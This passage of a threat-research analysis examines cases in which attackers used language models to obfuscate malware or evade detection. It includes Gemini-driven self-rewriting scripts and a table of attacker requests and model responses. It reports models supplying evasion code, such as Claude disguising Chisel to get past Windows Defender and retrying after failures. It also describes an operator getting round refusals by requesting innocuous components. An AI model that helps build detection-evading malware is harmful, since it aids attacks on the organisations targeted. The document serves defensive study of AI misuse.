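- obfuscation that was thorough but formulaic
- optional formatting around the script that the attack did not need

Several of these signs would also fit a conventional tool or a human author. Obfuscators are known for making formulaic changes, and they often build names by formula, as jfogs does. Microsoft notes that the optional formatting resembles examples in documentation, which a person could have copied. The comments are better evidence, because obfuscators usually remove comments and malware authors seldom write tidy ones. But this attacker had a reason to add them, since the file was meant to look like business software.

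Microsoft does not report testing Security Copilot on similar files of known origin, so we don't know how often it mistakes human-written code for AI-generated code. The analysts also asked about a file they already suspected. AI authorship is plausible, and Microsoft calls it only "likely".

Microsoft describes the campaign as limited and aimed mainly at organisations in the United States, but does not give the number of emails. It published a file name and a web domain from the campaign, both of which it saw only on 18 August.

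Microsoft's email filter used five signals to block the campaign. The sender had addressed the email to their own account and hidden the real recipients, the image file had a name that imitated a PDF, the link led to a domain that Microsoft already associated with phishing, and the website tracked visitors in a suspicious way. The fifth signal was the obfuscation, which the filter detected even though the business vocabulary may have made the code look harmless to a casual reader.

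Microsoft sells both the filter and the AI assistant, and it does not say which of the five signals would have been enough alone. Its account is good evidence that a filter with several kinds of information can stop such a file, but it gives little evidence about how a scanner that checks only the attachment's text would perform.

A conventional encoder could have produced the same disguise. Replacing characters with words from a list is a simple substitution code. A competent programmer could write a fixed-rule program to do it, and the output would look like business English whoever wrote the program. The attacker could have pasted the invisible dashboard into every file from a template.

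A model could still have saved the attacker time or made up for a lack of programming skill. In that case, it probably wrote a small obfuscator with a business theme, which the attacker could reuse without the model. Microsoft describes only one file, so there is no evidence that the attacker used a model to produce many variants. Microsoft also gives no VirusTotal count to compare with those for the Colombian files.

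### PROMPTFLUX, a script meant to rewrite itself

The attackers in Microsoft's case disguised their code before sending the email, whereas PROMPTFLUX was meant to keep changing its own code on the victim's computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes it as a VBScript program that requests new code from Google's Gemini model to evade antivirus software.

Google's researchers found the program in early June 2025. Its code for sending requests to Gemini and saving the answers in a log file was active, but the code for replacing the script with a new version was commented out, so the interpreter skipped it. In another version, the script asks Gemini to rewrite its entire code every hour. Google does not report how well any rewritten copy worked or whether scanners missed it.

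Google found no sign that anyone had used PROMPTFLUX against victims. It judged that the program was still in development or testing and could not compromise a device or network. The file names suggested that its author wanted money and planned to trick a wide range of people. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind the program.

Google gives a stronger impression in the summary at the start of its report, where it says attackers are "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" and names PROMPTFLUX among the examples. That description fits other programs in the report, such as PROMPTSTEAL, which a group working for the Russian government used against Ukraine. But PROMPTSTEAL uses a model to generate commands that collect information and documents, not to obfuscate code.

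A finished PROMPTFLUX would also have had trouble continuing to work, because errors accumulate when a script repeatedly rewrites itself. If each rewrite works with probability p, the chance that the script still works after n rewrites is pⁿ. The model in the Gothenburg thesis produced working code about 73% of the time. At that rate, 4% of copies would still work after ten hourly rewrites (0.73¹⁰ ≈ 0.04). At a 99% success rate, 79% would still work after a day and 18% after a week. These figures assume that each rewrite is independent and that nothing checks the new copy before it replaces the old one.

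The design also depends on Google, which can cancel the Gemini key that every copy needs. Behavioural detection could pick up the script's hourly requests to a language model. An attacker who runs a script through an obfuscator before sending it avoids both problems.

HONESTCUE, which Google first saw in September 2025, requests the code for its second stage from Gemini, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026). That stage downloads and runs further malware. A scanner that examines the first file does not find the second-stage code, because the file does not contain it. Google thinks a single developer or small group was still testing the idea, partly because all the samples on VirusTotal came from one submitter. Conventional malware can also fetch its next stage from a server, and Google does not compare the two methods.

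### Decoy code in attacks on Ukraine

Google Threat Intelligence Group's next report, the May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, describes two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that attackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain AI-written decoy code, which contributes nothing to the attack and makes the program look harmless.

Comments in CANFAIL mark the blocks of code that are never used. Google concludes that the attacker probably asked a model for large amounts of filler and that the model labeled the filler in its comments. LONGSTREAM, which downloads other malware, contains coherent code for administrative tasks unrelated to its purpose. Its code checks in 32 places whether the computer is on daylight saving time.

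Google saw both programs in use and inferred from the style of the code that a model had written the decoys. CANFAIL is the stronger case, because a human author would have little reason to label decoy code as unused. Google does not report how many organisations the attackers breached with these programs or how many scanners missed them.

Conventional obfuscators can also add dead code, but a model can write filler that makes sense as an ordinary program, which is hard to do with fixed rules. Some of LONGSTREAM's filler is like this, but a human reader would soon wonder about the 32 identical checks, and a scanner could count them. CANFAIL's comments would help an analyst find the malicious part faster. Human authors make similar mistakes, as the Spanish comments in the Colombian files show.

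These cases are better evidence than PROMPTFLUX that attackers use models for obfuscation, because the programs reached their targets. They don't show that the decoys worked better than those from a conventional tool.

### Readable scripts that attackers used anyway

Some attackers have used AI-written scripts without making them hard to read. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a PowerShell script that IBM researchers found on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026 and named Slopoly. The script let the attackers send commands to the server. Its extensive comments, careful error handling and accurate variable names led IBM to conclude that a model had probably written it.

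Slopoly cannot change its own code, although a comment in the script calls it "polymorphic", the term for malware that does. IBM thinks the script came from a builder, a program that assembles customised copies of malware, which may give each copy different function names. This would be conventional renaming, which IBM notes is standard practice for builders. The attackers also kept Slopoly running with a scheduled task named after a Windows component, but that name disguises the task, not the code.

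The Slopoly script gave the attackers, a group IBM calls Hive0163, access to the server for more than a week. They evidently did not need unreadable code to stay there, but this is weak evidence about detection because IBM does not say which security products were protecting the server. The group already had several private crypters. It also had other backdoors in the same network and used Slopoly late in the attack, perhaps as a trial. IBM describes the script as mediocre and thinks the main benefit to the attackers was faster development.

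The script from the June 2026 intrusion that SC Media reported was even easier to read. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, explains that an attacker logged in to a Windows server with stolen credentials and within minutes ran a PowerShell script to list the network's users and computers. The script's title described it as "100% Working" and "FULLY FIXED". It tried five ways to find the network's central server, printed its progress in several colours and produced a formatted report of the results. The attacker had left an example server name in the code where the real one belonged.

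Huntress found no attempt to hide what the script did. Its analysts recovered the script's full text from PowerShell's logs. About half an hour after running the script, the attacker brought in a legitimate program for copying files to online storage, and later a well-known tool for finding shared folders. Huntress concludes that the attacker cared more about speed than stealth.

Huntress points out that no signature existed for the script because it was new, but does not report whether an antivirus product scanned and missed it. With a model, a less skilled attacker can have a new script for each attack, which may reduce the need for an obfuscator in some cases.

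Attackers who use language models can still get poor results. Huntress' *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes an intruder whose PowerShell script looked AI-generated and contained stray Cyrillic text. The attack was noisy, and Huntress removed the intruder before the attack could spread further. In another case, an attacker tried to steal passwords from a non-profit's backup software using a script with misplaced comments and odd fragments.

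Readable text left in malicious code can also give defenders a new signature. COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange, writes detailed log messages about its activity, including each attempt to capture a password. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that these messages share a distinctive prefix that can identify the kit. Whoever built the kit probably used Lovable, a commercial service that generates websites from descriptions, and left the messages in.

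### What attackers asked the models for

Model providers can see the conversations in which attackers ask for code, while security companies usually cannot. But the model may not comply with a request, and even usable code may never be used against a victim. The table therefore separates requests, usable code and attacks for the cases that most clearly involve obfuscation or detection.

| Case | What the attacker wanted | What the model did | Known effect on victims |
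|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking malware developer (OpenAI, June 2025) | Help improving malware that used a conventional packer | Helped to debug and refine code | No evidence of widespread use |
| Russian-language operator (OpenAI, October 2025) | Malicious tools, including code for obfuscation and crypters | Refused openly malicious requests but supplied component code | Not established |
| APT41 (Google, August 2025) | Help with two public obfuscation libraries | Not reported | Not reported |
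| Ransomware seller (Anthropic, August 2025) | Ransomware with features to avoid detection | Supplied working code | No victims named |
| Data extortionist (Anthropic, August 2025) | Disguised versions of a network tool | Supplied them and tried again after failures | As many as 17 or more organisations affected, but the disguise's role is unclear |
| Russian espionage group (Anthropic, September 2026) | Automatic changes to malware that scanners had detected | Helped to rebuild the malware until it was undetected | Confirmed thefts, but not clearly because of the disguise |

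In OpenAI's October 2025 case, the company said its models refused requests that were "clearly malicious and lacked any legitimate application" (IT Brew, 2025). OpenAI also found that the operator obtained separate pieces of code, including code for obfuscation, and probably assembled them into malicious tools. None of these pieces was inherently malicious (The Hacker News, 2025). A count of refusals would therefore make the safeguards look more effective than they were for this operator.

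Refusals had a clearer effect on UNC795, Google's name for a Chinese group that used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Gemini did not comply when UNC795 tried to create capabilities that broke Google's rules. Google does not say whether any of those requests concerned obfuscation.

Some attackers used models alongside conventional obfuscation tools. In OpenAI's June 2025 case, which it called ScopeCreep, the developer opened a new account for each conversation and used it to make one small improvement to the malware. OpenAI reports that the developer used Themida, a commercial program that protects software from analysis, for obfuscation. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) adds that the developer knew Windows well. This fits the expectation that a skilled attacker would use a model for programming and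 keep using an existing tool for obfuscation.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT41, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, asked Gemini about two publicly available obfuscation libraries. Google later saw someone it thinks belonged to the same group give Gemini the instruction pages of public tools and ask for explanations and examples. Because the libraries already existed, Gemini's contribution would be the time the group saved in learning to use them. An experiment that compares a model's output with an obfuscator's would not measure that saving.

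The strongest case for a gain in skill is a ransomware seller in the United Kingdom. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how this person used Claude to develop ransomware and advertised it on criminal forums from at least January 2025. Without Claude, the seller seemed unable to write or fix the encryption or the features for avoiding detection. Anthropic could read the seller's conversations with Claude, which are better evidence for this judgement than the style of a finished program.

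The seller's prices show how much a disguise may be worth to other criminals:

| Product | Asking price |
|---|---|
| Ransomware program | $400 |
| Full kit with tools for managing victims | $800 |
| Crypter for Windows programs, advertised as "FUD" | $1,200 |

The crypter's asking price was three times that of the ransomware program and 20 times that of a lifetime licence for SeroXen. The crypter disguised compiled programs rather than scripts. Anthropic names no victims, gives no scan results for the crypter, and does not say how many copies the seller sold or how much of the crypter Claude wrote.

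A person who could not program had apparently begun selling such tools, which is a real gain in skill for the seller. The gain for customers is less clear, since they could already buy crypters elsewhere. Researchers who search criminal forums for talk of AI could also miss such a product, because its advertisement need not mention a model.

Anthropic reported that a data extortionist used Claude Code to break into networks and steal data, potentially from at least 17 organisations in a single month. Claude produced obfuscated versions of Chisel, a public program for carrying network traffic, to get it past Windows Defender. When the first attempts failed, Claude suggested other techniques and wrote a replacement that did not use Chisel's code. Such revision after detection is harder to automate with a fixed-rule tool. Anthropic does not report how many attempts it took or whether the attacks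 would have failed without the disguised program.

By 2026, a more capable group had automated that cycle. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware. If so, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it, then prepared it for live attacks. Public reports link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group, and Anthropic's identification is consistent with those reports.

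This case is the best evidence from real attacks that models can save time on keeping malware undetected. Agents did much of the revision that the group's skilled staff would normally do. Anthropic warns that attackers could now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders can develop them. Its account of the case gives no figures for the time saved, the number of rebuilds or how long the new versions stayed undetected.

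The malware consisted mainly of Windows programs, so the case is also indirect evidence about scripts. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, but some of its thefts didn't require hidden malware on the victim's computer. It took email from at least eight organisations by stealing access to their Microsoft 365 accounts.

In the same report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. This is close to marginal uplift, but Anthropic can observe only the attack that happened. To estimate what the attacker would have done without AI, it has to compare the attack with the usual work of similar groups.

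OpenAI's general conclusions have been more modest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports that in October 2025 the company believed most attackers were using AI to speed up established methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) again describes attackers combining models with traditional tools. The cases from that report highlighted in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) involve scams, harassment and political influence, so they provide no evidence about obfuscation.

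### How analysts infer that a model wrote the code

Without a provider's records, analysts have to judge authorship from the code. The Huntress script contains an example server name that the attacker never replaced, which Huntress considers the most obvious evidence of AI. But malware authors copied example code long before they had language models, and Lindsay Kaye, the HUMAN Security analyst, is more cautious about such leftovers. In her autumn 2026 interview with Help Net Security, she says placeholder names suggest the author took the code from somewhere else, which could be a website or a model.

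Several signs together are more convincing than one. The Huntress script also had a title that looked like the end of a long exchange with a chatbot, and it contained five methods for a job that normally needs one or two. Kaye adds that professional programmers also aim to write tidy, well-planned code, so not all such code comes from a model.

The reliability of these signs depends on how common AI-written code is. Suppose that models wrote 20 of every 100 malicious scripts, and that tidy comments and excess structure appear in 80% of those scripts and 20% of the ones people wrote. An analyst would find the signs in 16 AI-written scripts and 16 human ones, so attributing them all to AI would be wrong half the time. If models wrote 50 of every 100, the signs would appear in 40 AI-written scripts and 10 human ones, and the analyst would be right 80% of the time. These numbers are invented,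 and nobody has published the real error rates for the signs in these case reports.

Obfuscation removes some signs that a model wrote the code, such as comments, and can imitate others, such as the formulaic structure that Security Copilot attributed to a model. Kaye notes that compilation also removes comments, although the messages a program writes to its log may survive. Case reports are therefore likely to overrepresent attackers who were careless with a model's output.

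Kaye still sees attackers using custom techniques and conventional obfuscation toolkits, such as O-MVLL for compiled programs. Both can make analysis very difficult. She says that, to her knowledge, she has not analysed any malware written entirely by AI in her current job. Her work focuses on advertising fraud, so her experience may not represent the whole field. It shows that conventional tools remained useful to some attackers in late 2026, when much better models were available than those in the published experiments.

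### Would the attackers have managed without a model?

The cases show that some attackers use models for obfuscation, including against real targets. They cannot show how common this is, because providers and security companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. Providers also cannot see what attackers do when they run open models on their own computers, and security companies tend to write about attacks they detected.

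Selection bias in case reports could make model-assisted obfuscation look more or less common than it is. A company may publish a striking case and leave out many routine attacks that used a free obfuscator. It may also miss the attackers who used a model most successfully. Adding more case reports chosen in the same way cannot correct either error.

Some reports show what alternatives the attacker had. Hive0163 already owned private crypters, the ScopeCreep developer was using Themida, and APT41 was asking about libraries that anyone could download. A conventional encoder could have produced the disguise in Microsoft's phishing case. In these cases, a model may have saved time, but the attackers did not need it to obfuscate code.

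The ransomware seller did depend on a model, at least for writing the code. Without Claude, the seller might have tried to write a crypter alone, but could also have bought or copied one, or given up the business. Anthropic's records show which parts of the work the seller could not do, but not which of these alternatives the seller would have chosen.

One attempt to use Claude provides rare evidence of what attackers did after a provider blocked them. In October 2024, members of a North Korean operation that tricks software developers with fake job offers created four accounts. Anthropic banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the others before sending any requests. Anthropic thinks the group may have wanted help with improving its malware or hiding it in npm packages. Without those accounts, the operation still developed new malware and, according to outside researchers, compromised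 more than 140 victims. It may have used another company's model.
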